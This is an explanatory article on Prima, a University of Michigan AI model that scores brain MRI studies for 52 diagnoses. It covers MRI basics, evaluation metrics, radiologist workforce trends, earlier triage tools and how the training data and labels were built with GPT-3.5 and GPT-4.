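# Prima, the University of Michigan's AI model for reading brain MRI scans

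## What Prima does, and what is needed to judge it

Prima is an AI model that reads MRI scans of the brain. It takes in a patient's complete examination and within seconds produces a score for each of 52 diagnoses, a level of urgency and a suggestion of which specialist should see the patient. Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the University of Michigan, led the group of computer scientists and doctors who built it. Their article, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on February 6, 2026, reports a test on 29,431 examinations from one year of the university health system's patients. Prima's mean AUROC over the 52 diagnoses was 92.0%. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without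 it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

The word "diagnoses" is a little loose, because the 52 include signs such as midline shift (one half of the brain pushing across into the other's space) and traces of earlier surgery, such as a catheter or an opening in the skull, as well as tumors, strokes, infections and malformations, according to the preprint of the same title (Lyu, Harake and colleagues, 2025). Several can be true of one patient, so the model in effect makes 52 separate yes-or-no predictions. It does not write an account of the scan, which the group lists as future work. The test ran offline, so no doctor acted on Prima's output.

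### What the scanner records

An MRI scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field and sends in pulses of radio waves. Hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water and fat, absorb some of the energy and give off a faint signal as they settle back. The speed at which they settle varies by tissue and is described by two time constants, T1 and T2. By changing the timing of the pulses, the operator can make an image depend mostly on one or the other. Radiologists call a set of images taken with one group of settings a sequence, and the whole examination a study.

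Each sequence is a stack of slices through the head. The US guidance on these scans, the American College of Radiology's *ACR–ASNR–SPR Practice Parameter for the Performance and Interpretation of Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, sets a maximum slice thickness of 5 millimeters and calls for images of the entire brain in more than one plane. Its typical protocol consists of T1, T2, a variant of T2 known as FLAIR, and diffusion imaging.

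The quickest way to tell T1 from T2 images is to look at the cerebrospinal fluid, the clear liquid in and around the brain. It is dark on T1 and white on T2, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Acute Ischemic Stroke*. T1 images show anatomy most clearly. T2 images are sensitive to water, so they show many abnormalities well, because damaged tissue tends to swell with water. One example is the swelling around a tumor, according to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026).

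Healthy fluid also appears white on T2, so a damaged patch next to one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers can blend into it. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) suppresses the signal from the fluid while the damage stays bright. The standard example is the patches that multiple sclerosis leaves beside those chambers.

Diffusion imaging measures how freely water molecules move. They move much more freely between cells than inside them. When a stroke cuts off the blood supply, cells swell with trapped water, and the area stands out on the scan. The American College of Radiology considers diffusion imaging essential for assessing conditions such as strokes and abscesses.

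For some questions the radiologist also wants contrast, an injection of a compound of the metal gadolinium, which looks very bright on T1. The barrier between the bloodstream and the brain normally keeps the compound out. Where a tumor, an abscess or inflammation has broken that barrier, the compound leaks through and the spot appears bright. Small amounts of gadolinium can remain in the body's tissues, and nobody yet knows whether this matters. According to the College's guidance, most experts consider the compounds safe, but doctors should give them only when there is a clinical reason. Another type of scan, susceptibility imaging, makes tiny bleeds, calcium deposits and clots much easier to find.

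A radiologist with only one of these sequences would miss some information, and the same is true of Prima to a degree. Lyu and colleagues reran the model with some sequences removed. Without T2 and FLAIR, its performance dropped most for diagnoses such as viral encephalitis (an infection of the brain), large strokes and swelling. Without T1 and contrast, it dropped most for diagnoses such as meningioma (a tumor of the brain's lining) and tumors that had spread from elsewhere in the body. This is roughly what a radiologist would predict. The drops were modest, at about three percentage points of AUROC or less, which suggests that the sequences contain much of the same information.

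### From referral to report

A doctor orders a scan to answer a question. The College's list of reasons for a brain MRI has 21 entries, including headache with neurological signs, sudden confusion, head injury, seizures, dementia, hearing loss and checking whether a tumor is responding to treatment. The request must give the patient's symptoms or relevant history, and the guidance adds that a specific reason or a provisional diagnosis helps. This information affects which sequences the patient gets. It also affects how the radiologist interprets them, because many abnormalities look alike. Radiologists often answer with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could each explain the images. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) advises that, given a well-defined question and some context, the radiologist may be able to narrow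 this list to a few likely candidates.

The group's figures for its training archive work out to an average of about 25 sequences and 1,600 slices per study. That is far more than one would expect from the four-part protocol, because the archive can hold the same type of image in several planes, before and after contrast, and in recomputed views.

The radiologist describes what the study shows in a written radiology report. Lyu and colleagues reproduce one for a 73-year-old man with lung cancer that had spread to his brain. It opens with his history and the reason for the scan, which was that the disease was advancing in his liver and lungs. It then lists the technique, here T1 before and after contrast, T2, FLAIR and diffusion. After that it gives a long section of findings, many of them normal, and ends with a short conclusion, which radiologists call the impression. The radiologist found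 a stable tumor deposit in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, some age-related loss of volume, and signs of long-standing disease in the small blood vessels, but no fresh bleeding.

Two of those judgments depend on more than the images. The FLAIR and T2 sequences showed scattered bright spots in the white matter, which the radiologist called nonspecific but attributed to small-vessel disease because of the man's age. Calling a tumor "stable" requires an earlier scan for comparison.

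Prima receives some of this surrounding information, including patients' histories and the reasons for their scans. Samir Harake, one of the first authors, said in the university's announcement, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI in seconds*, that the model "works like a radiologist" in combining this information with the images. The comparison is limited, because Prima scores one study at a time and doesn't receive earlier scans.

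### Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUROC

Prima produces a number for each diagnosis, and somebody has to decide how high that number must be to count as a "yes". The basic measures of performance depend on this threshold. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly.

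Take five patients. Two have a brain tumor, and a model gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The other three do not, and they get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The results depend on where the threshold goes:

| Threshold | Scores above it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.65 | 0.9, 0.7 | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 100% | 67% | 80% |
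| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 100% | 33% | 60% |

The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 give the same accuracy, but the first misses half the tumors and the second misses none. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed tumor is compared with a false alarm. Lyu and colleagues regard a missed diagnosis as the worse error for a screening tool, so they treat sensitivity as the most important measure. That seems right for a tumor, though a tool that raises too many false alarms soon stops being useful.

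AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Among all pairs of one patient with a tumor and one without, it is the share in which the patient with the tumor has the higher score. There are six such pairs here. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three scores from patients without a tumor, while 0.6 is higher than 0.4 and 0.2 but lower than 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%.

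The name comes from another way of reaching the same number. Plot sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, for every possible threshold, and measure the area under the resulting curve. Here the curve runs at a height of one half for the first third of its width and at full height for the rest, and ½ × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ is again five sixths. (Readers who go to the preprint should know that the formula printed there for the false positive rate is actually the one for specificity.)

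AUROC is more useful than plain accuracy here mainly because many brain diseases are rare. Dandy–Walker malformation, a defect present from birth in which part of the cerebellum fails to develop properly, occurs in 335 of the 221,147 studies the group used to train Prima. A model that always answered "no" would be 99.8% accurate on those studies but miss every case. Its AUROC would be 50%, the same as guessing. An accuracy figure, including the "up to 97.5% accuracy" in the university's announcement, therefore means little unless the reader knows how common the condition is.

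AUROC, however, does not show how many of the flagged patients are actually ill. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for Dandy–Walker malformation would have an AUROC that looks excellent. If it were used on 100,000 patients, and the malformation were as rare among them as in the Michigan archive, about 150 would have it. The model would flag 135 of them, along with nearly 10,000 people who don't have it, so only about one in 75 flagged patients would have the malformation.

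A mean over 52 diagnoses gives each one equal weight, so a malformation that turns up a few dozen times a year counts as much as a common stroke. A weak result on one diagnosis can also be masked by strong results on the others.

Calculating any of these measures also requires a record of who really has the condition. For Prima's main test, that record was the radiologist's report, from which a language model extracted the labels. A high score therefore means close agreement with what Michigan's radiologists wrote. If Prima found something a radiologist had missed, the test would count Prima as wrong.

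### Neural networks, embeddings and foundation models

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Developers give it examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the calculation often works on new examples too. Developers don't write rules for recognizing a tumor, so it can be hard to work out what a given answer was based on.

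Partway through its calculation, the network converts its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the embeddings are good, similar inputs have similar lists. Lyu and colleagues checked this for Prima by finding the 20 training studies with the closest embeddings to each test patient with Dandy–Walker malformation. On average, about four of the 20 had the same malformation, compared with about one in 660 in the archive as a whole.

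Embeddings like these make possible a foundation model, which developers train once on a large and varied body of data and then adapt to many tasks. The older approach was to build a separate model for each task and collect labeled scans for each one. BrainIAC, another model for brain MRI, is a foundation model. Its developers first trained it on unlabeled scans, then adapted it to estimate brain age, predict dementia risk, identify tumor mutations and forecast survival. The trade publication DOTmed reported that it matched or beat more specialized systems, especially where labeled scans for the task were scarce. The term "foundation model" describes how people build and reuse a system, so it doesn't guarantee that the system does any particular job well.

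A vision language model is trained on images together with text. Radiology suits this method unusually well because hospital archives already hold a specialist's description of nearly every scan, and labeling hundreds of thousands of studies by hand would not be feasible. Some vision language models generate sentences about an image. Others only measure how well an image and a text match, and Prima was trained this way. Fromson's definition, a system that handles "video, images and text in real time", is too broad, since neither video nor real-time processing is involved. Hollon's description of Prima as "ChatGPT for medical imaging" could also mislead, because doctors cannot ask it questions. Lyu and colleagues list question answering among the tasks left for future work.

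## Rising demand for brain scans, and the AI tools that came before Prima

Hospitals around the world perform about 100 million MRI studies a year, and 20 to 30% of them concern neurological disease, according to Lyu and colleagues. They cite no source, so these figures give only a rough idea of scale. They have firmer evidence from their own hospitals. The number of MRI studies in the University of Michigan's archive has doubled about every six years for two decades, a growth rate of roughly 12% a year.

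Michigan's growth may not be typical, because a university hospital can grow by drawing patients from other hospitals. Projections for the United States are much lower. Researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, part of the American College of Radiology (ACR), expect demand for MRI to grow by 17% by 2055, or about half a percent a year, the ACR reports. Although this is a national forecast and Michigan's figure is past growth at a single institution, the gap is too wide to treat Michigan's growth as the general rule.

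### The supply of radiologists

Growing demand for scans causes delays only if the number of people who can read them grows more slowly. The most complete recent count comes from the UK, where every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Over the past five years, complex imaging there grew by 5.9% a year and the workforce that reads it by 3.9%, which adds up to about 10% more complex scans per radiologist. The gap widened in the latest year, when complex imaging grew by 9% and the workforce by 4.3%.

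The College puts the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, up from 29% a year earlier, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030. These numbers need a little caution because they depend on the College's view of how many radiologists safe care requires, its method has changed over the years, and it campaigns for more training posts. Other evidence also suggests a shortage. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 12.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. In England, nearly a million scan results, covering all parts of the body, took more than a month to be ready in 2025, according to NHS figures in AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*.

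The shortage is less severe in the United States. The number of radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, but the share leaving the workforce each year more than doubled, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Subspecialists, who include experts in brain imaging, were 37% more likely to leave than generalists. If radiologists keep leaving at the recent rate, the American College of Radiology expects the workforce to be 20.9% larger in 2055. Projected growth in demand ranges from 17% for MRI to 25% for CT, so today's shortage would persist but not get much worse. According to a federal forecast from December 2025, there will be enough radiologists to meet 90% of demand in 2038.

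The future number of radiologists depends heavily on how many doctors the country trains. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* summarizes an earlier projection from the same institute, in which the workforce grows by 25.7% by 2055 if training posts stay at their 2024 level and by 40.3% if they increase.

Both colleges also think that doctors order too many scans. According to the British census, new clinical guidelines often add imaging without anyone checking whether radiologists are available to read it, and many scans do not help the patient. Ordering fewer scans might therefore reduce some of the demand that AI developers hope to meet.

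### Michigan's delays

At Michigan, the average time from the scan to when the referring doctor can read the report rose from about 18 hours in 2012 to more than 2.25 days in 2024. It has risen every year since 2019. Lyu and colleagues say they calculated this turnaround time from the timestamps in their training archive, but that archive ends in May 2023. They don't explain where the 2024 figure comes from. The most likely source is their test year, which ran until the end of May 2024.

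Most patients get their reports fairly quickly, but a minority wait a long time and raise the average. For example, if 90 patients wait one day each and ten wait 13.5 days each, the average is 2.25 days, and those ten account for 60% of all the days spent waiting. Michigan's data follow this general pattern, since waits of more than two days make up most of the total waiting time.

The group found that patients from sparsely populated areas were two to five times as likely as those from urban areas to wait a week for a report, and the gap was widest in Northwest Michigan and the Upper Peninsula. Patients scanned on a weekend were twice as likely as those scanned on a weekday to wait three days or more.

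These are ratios of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of chances. If 1% of city patients wait a week, five times the odds means that 4.8% of rural patients do. The difference is larger for common events. If 20% of weekday patients wait three days, twice the odds means that 33% of weekend patients do, not 40%. The group later used the same divisions by population, region and day to check whether Prima works equally well for everyone.

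There is little evidence on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of people to read the scans. Turnaround is measured from the scan, so it doesn't include the wait for an appointment. In the February 2025 preprint, Lyu and colleagues reported only that turnaround had increased. The December 2025 version adds that this happened "due to increasing radiology volumes". Both versions also list other influences, including the complexity of the study, the need for a specialist's interpretation and the general efficiency of the health system. The added claim is based on a correlation between turnaround and volume, and neither version describes any adjustment for how hard the scans were to read. If studies became more complicated over the same years, each would have taken longer, and the graph would look much the same.

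Rising volume also doesn't fully explain the longer turnaround times. The archive grew throughout the two decades, but turnaround was shortest in 2012 and began rising steadily only in 2019. Presumably staffing kept up for a while and then fell behind, or something else changed. Yearly counts of Michigan radiologists would help to settle this, but the group doesn't give any.

The weekend effect does seem to come from limited reading capacity at weekends. A hospital can have enough radiologists over the whole week and still leave Saturday's routine scans until Monday. The rural effect is harder to interpret, because a patient's address has no direct bearing on how long a radiologist needs. People who travel from the Upper Peninsula to a university hospital may have unusual illnesses that only a few specialists can assess. Scans from outlying hospitals may also take longer to reach the right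 person. A shortage of rural radiologists may also contribute. The Royal College of Radiologists' *The state of the clinical radiology workforce* reports worse shortages in rural parts of the UK, and American practices with rural sites lose radiologists at a 16% higher rate than other American practices. But Michigan's comparison comes from one health system and does not separate these explanations.

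The cause affects what a tool like Prima could do. Prima processes a study in under three seconds, but a radiologist still has to write the report. It could spare an urgent study one of the longest waits by moving it up the queue, but someone else would then wait a little longer, because triage adds no readers. Whether such tools shorten urgent waits in practice is a separate question. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments use AI in some form, and more than half use it to help interpret images. Of those, nearly three-quarters told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload.

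### The first triage tools

Developers had been trying to reorder the queue for years before Prima. Much of the early work used computed tomography (CT), which builds images from X-rays and is the usual way to look for bleeding in the head. In *Advanced machine learning in action*, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues trained a neural network on 37,074 head CT studies to detect only bleeding inside the skull, so that patients who had it could move up the queue.

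In 2018, Joseph Titano and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, took a broader approach. They trained a network on 37,236 head CT scans to separate critical findings, such as strokes and bleeds, from non-critical ones. The two categories, which radiologists had defined in advance, covered hundreds of diagnoses. The researchers then ran a randomized trial in a simulated hospital, with the network sorting the queue of scans.

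In its 2018 announcement, Mount Sinai emphasized that the network took 1.2 seconds per scan and raised an alarm 150 times faster than a doctor could read the images. Its accuracy was less impressive, with an AUROC of 0.73 on 180 test images, according to the review *Computational Approaches for Acute Traumatic Brain Injury Image Recognition*. Even so, it placed significantly more of the critical scans near the top of the queue. A triage tool can be less accurate than a radiologist and still be useful, because the alternative is often to read scans in the order they arrive.

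MRI is harder because one study contains several sequences that look quite different from each other. Romane Gauriau and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in *A Deep Learning-based Model for Detecting Abnormalities on Brain MR Images for Triaging* (2021) by using only FLAIR images and classifying each study only as "likely normal" or "likely abnormal". One model, trained on 2,839 patients, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 1,489 patients from a different institution, judged against radiology reports.

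Testing at another institution is demanding because scanners, settings and patients all differ, so 0.78 is more informative than a higher score from the hospital that supplied the training data. The Michigan group later used 0.78 as the reference point for calculating how many patients its own test needed. The gap between 0.78 and Prima's mean of 92.0% doesn't measure progress, because Gauriau's network was tested on one broad question with patients at an unfamiliar hospital, and Prima on 52 narrower ones with patients from the health system that supplied its training data.

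The label "abnormal" is also of limited use to a radiologist, since it covers everything from an old scar to a fresh bleed. Gauriau said in RSNA's *AI-based System Could Help Triage Brain MRIs* that the researchers hoped to add detail, such as whether an abnormality looked more like a tumor or an inflammation.

### Why the tools were narrow

The main obstacle to going further was that radiologists, already short of time, had to label the training scans by hand, and every new category meant more labeling. Wood, Guilhem and colleagues (2024) point out in *A self-supervised text-vision framework for automated brain abnormality detection* that a network trained on scans labeled only "tumor" cannot learn to distinguish one type of tumor from another until someone relabels those scans by type.

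The available data also encouraged developers to build a separate tool for each disease. Ghamizi, Kanli and colleagues (2025), in *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?*, reviewed 161 brain imaging datasets and 86 models. They describe data that are scattered among many owners and hard to share for legal and technical reasons. Different diseases also call for different scans, so stroke datasets tend to contain diffusion images, while multiple sclerosis datasets tend to contain T2 and FLAIR images.

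Even within one hospital, one patient's study may have four sequences and another's thirty, with different names, angles and slice thicknesses. Most neural networks need inputs of a fixed form, so the easy solution is to pick one sequence, resize it and discard the rest. *Automated triaging of head MRI examinations using convolutional neural networks* (2021), for example, used T2 images. But some diseases barely appear on the chosen sequence. Memory is another constraint, because an average Michigan study has too many images for a large conventional network to process at once on the group's hardware.

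*Automated detection of critical findings in multi-parametric brain MRI* did combine several types of MRI image, but only to look for a few urgent problems. In *AI accurately reads brain MRIs in seconds*, Murphy contrasts Prima with "earlier AI tools that focus on just one disease". That description fits the bleeding detector but oversimplifies the field as a whole. Titano's network covered hundreds of diagnoses, and Gauriau's covered tumors, bleeds and strokes, although neither gave a specific diagnosis.

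### Learning from reports

Wood and colleagues avoided the labeling problem by using specialists' reports in place of labels. Two London hospital groups gave them all 81,936 head MRI examinations of adults from 2008 to 2019, each with its report.

The researchers first trained a language model, NeuroBERT, on 50,523 of the reports. They hid 15% of the words or word fragments and trained the model to guess them from the context. Then they trained it to tell whether a short summary belonged with the detailed findings from a report. A summary contains only the important points, so the model had to learn which parts of the findings mattered. After training, NeuroBERT could turn any report, or any single sentence, into an embedding of 768 numbers.

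The researchers then trained eight networks, one for each common type of sequence, to turn a scan into 768 numbers as close as possible to those of its report, as measured by the average squared difference. The networks also took the patient's age as input, because more brain shrinkage is normal at 80 than at 40.

To use the system on a new scan, someone writes a sentence such as "there is an acute stroke". NeuroBERT converts the sentence into a list of numbers. If this list and the scan's list are pictured as arrows, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers also set negative values to 0. They call this approach zero-shot because nobody has to train a new classifier for each disease.

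To classify examinations as normal or abnormal, Wood and colleagues compared each sequence with a sentence describing a normal brain, subtracted the similarity score from one, and took the highest resulting score in the examination. On 800 test examinations that three specialists had labeled by looking at the images, this method achieved an AUROC of 0.950. The best single sequence, T2, reached 0.925, and the worst, a T1 sequence with contrast, reached 0.769. Using several sequences helps because some abnormalities are visible on only some of them. One patient had a tumor deposit visible only on a T1 scan with contrast, and another had a tiny bleed visible only on diffusion images and on a type of scan sensitive to blood.

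Results for specific diseases were more mixed:

| Condition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Acute stroke | 0.943 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.935 |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 0.890 |
| Meningioma | 0.882 |
| Hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain) | 0.810 |

These are good scores for a system trained without labels for any of the five. However, the test scans came from the same hospitals as the training data, so the increase from Gauriau's 0.78 to 0.950 partly reflects an easier test.

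Each of the system's eight networks processed only one MRI sequence, and the final score was the highest of theirs. The system therefore couldn't compare sequences as a radiologist does. For example, a bright patch on FLAIR may mean one thing if the diffusion image is also bright and another if it isn't. A false alarm from any one network was also enough to make the whole study look abnormal.

### Training on a whole health system

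Meanwhile, a group at New York University trained a language model, NYUTron, on a hospital's own records, using doctors' notes about patients and no images (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*). One member of the group, Eric Oermann, had also been the senior author of Titano's CT study. NYUTron beat established methods based on structured data by 5 to 15% AUROC on a range of hospital predictions, and the team also tested it in live use, according to *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*.

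Lyu and colleagues cite this work at the start of their argument. Companies had built general vision language models from images and captions on the internet, and a health system's archive of scans and reports offers similar material. If developers used the whole archive, without choosing diseases or sequences in advance, it would give them rare and common conditions, including studies that were messy or incomplete. They could then train one model that accepts whatever a patient's study contains.

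A model trained on one institution's reports learns what the radiologists there tend to mention or leave out, and its training data reflect the mix of patients that doctors refer to that institution. A larger archive from the same place doesn't remove either problem.

Prima's approach was also less new than the term "health system-scale" suggests. The London group had already used every adult examination from two large hospital groups over more than a decade, and had used reports for training. Michigan's archive is about 2.7 times as large and includes children. The bigger change is that Prima combines all the sequences in a study into one embedding before it makes any prediction.

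A direct comparison with the London system would help show how much this combination adds, but Lyu and colleagues left that system out of their tests because they could find no public version. Wood and colleagues had released NeuroBERT, but that is only the half of the system that reads text.

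## Assembling 221,147 studies from the hospital archive, May 2023

Hospitals store their scans in a digital archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which radiologists also use to view them. Michigan's archive runs on Sectra software, and researchers can search it through an interface. On May 31, 2023, Lyu and colleagues searched for every MRI study of the head, brain, eye sockets, face or neck completed through the previous day, and found 279,908.

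The group then dropped 56,502 studies that had no radiology report, 1,744 that had fewer than two valid sequences and 515 with corrupted metadata, the technical information stored with the images. This left 221,147 studies, which the group named UM-220K. Both 2025 versions of the preprint give the same starting and final totals, while the journal abstract by Lyu and colleagues gives only "over 220,000".

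Filtering removed about a fifth of the search results, nearly all because they had no report. The group doesn't explain why so many reports were missing. One likely reason is that referred patients bring scans from other hospitals, but the reports stay behind. If so, the filter mostly removed scans that referred patients had before they came to Michigan. In any case, the group's statement that UM-220K includes "all patients treated or referred" to the health system is too strong.

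The other two filters removed few studies, but those studies may not have been a random sample. For example, a study with only one usable sequence may come from a patient who was too ill or frightened to stay in the scanner.

### What the set contains

The 221,147 studies come from more than 170,000 patients and contain 5.6 million sequences. That is about 1.3 studies per patient on average, but people with a tumor or multiple sclerosis often have repeated scans, while many others need only one. The number of studies showing a disease can therefore be well above the number of patients who have it. For example, Prima may have learned from noticeably fewer than 335 patients with Dandy–Walker malformation, a rare condition that appears in 335 studies.

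The figure of 5.6 million depends on what counts as a sequence. *Towards Scalable Language-Image Pre-training for 3D Medical Imaging* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar set from the same health system, with 220,993 brain MRI studies but only 3.13 million sequences. That is about 14 per study, compared with about 25 in UM-220K. Three-quarters of the studies in the 2025 paper had 17 sequences or fewer, and the largest had 162. Since the two sets have almost the same number of studies, the researchers probably applied different rules about which images to keep, for example whether to include those recomputed from other images. The number of studies is a better guide to how much Prima could learn, because each study has only one report.

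The group then turned all the images to the same orientation, resized each slice to 256 by 256 pixels and converted the slice thickness to 4 millimeters or more. Routine sequences often have slices about that thick already, so this changes them little. But some modern sequences have slices of about 1 millimeter, and merging those could blur a very small abnormality. Lyu and colleagues write that Prima works "without preprocessing", but they mean that nobody has to choose the sequences or prepare them by hand.

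### Whom the set represents

The patients range in age from newborns to people in their nineties. Between 52 and 58% are female, among both children and adults. Most patients live in Michigan, but some live in other states, and the set includes scans from several medical centers. The busiest imaging centers are in populous areas with higher median incomes, so the set has fewer scans from the rural north of the state, where patients wait longest for their reports.

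About 40% of the studies show no significant abnormality. The other 130,000 or more provide unusually many examples of disease. A university hospital receives difficult cases from other hospitals, so it sees more rare tumors and malformations than a community hospital does. This helps with training, but it also makes the frequency of each disease in UM-220K a poor guide to its frequency elsewhere.

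The archive goes back more than two decades, but the set is weighted toward recent years. If the number of studies doubles every six years, about half date from the last six. Prima's training scans therefore came mostly from fairly modern scanners, which is useful because it would read new scans.

The archive doesn't include patients whose local hospital handled their whole case, or people who never had an MRI because they couldn't afford one, lived too far away or had an implant that made scanning unsafe. It also provides little evidence of how well a model would work in countries with different scanners and different common diseases, such as brain infections that are rare in Michigan but common in parts of Africa and Asia.

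### Shortening the reports with GPT-3.5

Prima learned by matching scans with reports, but full radiology reports are poorly suited to this. The report on the 73-year-old man with lung cancer, described earlier, gives the scanner's magnet strength and the contrast dose. A network can detect from the images whether a patient received contrast, so it could rely partly on that clue to find the right report without learning anything about tumors. Individual radiologists also have favorite phrases, which could provide similar shortcuts.

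Lyu and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, shorten every report. They used a version that complies with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. Their worked example uses the same man's report and has three stages.

In the first stage, GPT-3.5 reduced the report to six numbered points. Four described something present: a stable tumor deposit in the cerebellum, a loss of brain volume normal for his age, long-standing small-vessel disease and small cysts in the sinuses. The other two listed things the radiologist had looked for and not found, including fresh bleeding and a Chiari malformation, in which the lower part of the cerebellum sits too low in the skull. The second stage removed these two points. The third removed descriptions of size and comparisons with earlier scans, such as "small" for the cysts and "stable" for the tumor deposit.

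Removing the comparisons makes sense because Prima doesn't receive the earlier scans, so it has no basis for predicting a word like "stable". Size is visible in the images and often matters to the patient, so removing it is harder to justify. After this step, tumors 4 millimeters and 4 centimeters across can have the same description.

The shortened text can also sound more certain than the radiologist was. The radiologist's findings gave small-vessel disease only as the likely explanation for the bright spots, but the summary lists it without that qualification. The radiologist's own conclusion also leaves out the doubt, so GPT-3.5 is not the only source of the added certainty.

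*Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes a different way to handle long reports. A language model sorts every sentence into one of eight clinical sections, so normal findings remain available for training. The Michigan method discards normal findings, which makes the text shorter and more uniform but removes explicit statements that a particular structure is healthy.

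The group has fairly good evidence that shortening the reports helped. When they trained Prima on full reports instead, the mean AUROC of the version that sees only images fell from 90.1% to 87.5%. Embeddings of the shortened reports also grouped more neatly by diagnosis.

There is less evidence on whether the summaries were accurate. In the December 2025 version, the group compared GPT-3.5's summaries of 100 studies from the test year with summaries by human experts. Prima matched scans to both kinds of summary about equally well, succeeding on 53 to 55% of attempts. This suggests that Prima hadn't become dependent on GPT-3.5's style. However, the test doesn't measure how often GPT-3.5 left out findings or added false ones, and 100 studies are too few to detect a modest difference.

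### Assigning the 52 labels

The summaries were enough for matching scans with text. To train and test the part of Prima that predicts diagnoses, the group also needed a yes or no for each of the 52 conditions in each study, or about 11.5 million answers.

The group chose the 52 diagnoses to cover a wide range of diseases that doctors can act on. A patient whose only disease is not on the list gets 52 negative labels, just like a healthy person. Scarring of the hippocampus, a common cause of epilepsy, is not on the list.

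Labeling had two steps. First, a keyword search picked out the reports that might contain a given diagnosis. For subdural hematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and its outer covering, the search required both "subdural" and "hemat". The group then gave GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, the diagnosis and its keywords and asked for a yes-or-no answer.

The keyword search presumably saved a lot of money, since most reports never mention most of the 52 conditions. GPT-4 still had to distinguish diagnoses from mere mentions, because radiologists spend much of a report ruling things out. The lung cancer patient's report, for example, mentions "Chiari malformation" only to say that he doesn't have one.

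### Checking GPT-4 against an expert

To test the labels, the group compared GPT-4's answers with those of one expert in neuroradiology, Anna-Katharina Meissner, who is also one of the article's authors. They did this for five diagnoses, with 100 reports for each:

| Diagnosis | Agreement | Expert yes, GPT-4 no | Expert no, GPT-4 yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischemic stroke | 94% | 1 | 5 |
| Brain abscess | 96% | 2 | 2 |
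| Arachnoid cyst | 93% | 7 | 0 |
| Meningioma | 93% | 5 | 2 |
| Chiari malformation | 94% | 0 | 6 |

(The group labeled the axes only for Chiari malformation, so the last two columns assume that the other four results have the same layout.)

The mean agreement is 94%, and the 30 disagreements split evenly between missed diagnoses and false ones, but the balance differs a lot by disease. GPT-4 missed seven of the 73 arachnoid cysts, which are pockets of fluid in the brain's lining, but never reported one that the expert didn't. For Chiari malformation, it missed none, but six of its 29 positive answers were wrong.

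Lyu and colleagues report agreement of 94.0 ± 1.1%, where the 1.1 is only the spread among the five diagnoses. With 100 reports per diagnosis, the true agreement for any one of them could easily be anywhere from about 88 to 97%.

The group also calls GPT-4's accuracy "comparable to expert human annotators", but its check involved only one expert, so it can't support that comparison. If a second expert had labeled the same reports, the group could have seen how often two specialists disagree, and some of GPT-4's apparent errors might have turned out to be matters of opinion. Elsewhere the article puts the accuracy of expert neuroradiologists at over 94%, but that figure is for reading scans, which is much harder than finding a diagnosis in a written report.

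The remaining 47 labels had no such check. The exact number is slightly higher, because the list of 52 has no single entry for ischemic stroke, only separate ones for large-vessel strokes and lacunar strokes (small strokes deep in the brain). The five diagnoses come from different categories, which is reassuring, but all have fairly standard names. GPT-4 may have found it harder to distinguish low-grade from high-grade gliomas, for example, where radiologists often hedge.

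### Where the labels can go wrong

The check also provides little evidence about the keyword search. The expert judged 84 of the 100 meningioma reports and 73 of the 100 arachnoid cyst reports to be positive. Those shares are far too high for a random sample of the archive, so the reports probably came from those that had already passed the search. If so, the check could not detect diagnoses that the search had missed.

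If the search for subdural hematomas required both "subdural" and "hemat", it would miss reports that said "subdural hemorrhage" or "SDH". Those studies would get a negative label without GPT-4 reading their reports. Michigan's radiologists may word their reports consistently enough that this rarely happens, but nobody outside the group can tell without knowing how many positive reports the search missed.

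False positives could be a bigger problem for rare diagnoses, especially those that radiologists often mention to rule them out. In the check, GPT-4 wrongly labeled six of 77 negative reports as positive, or about 8%. If 20,000 reports mentioned Chiari malformation and 1,000 of those patients had it, that error rate would add nearly 1,500 false cases to the 1,000 real ones.

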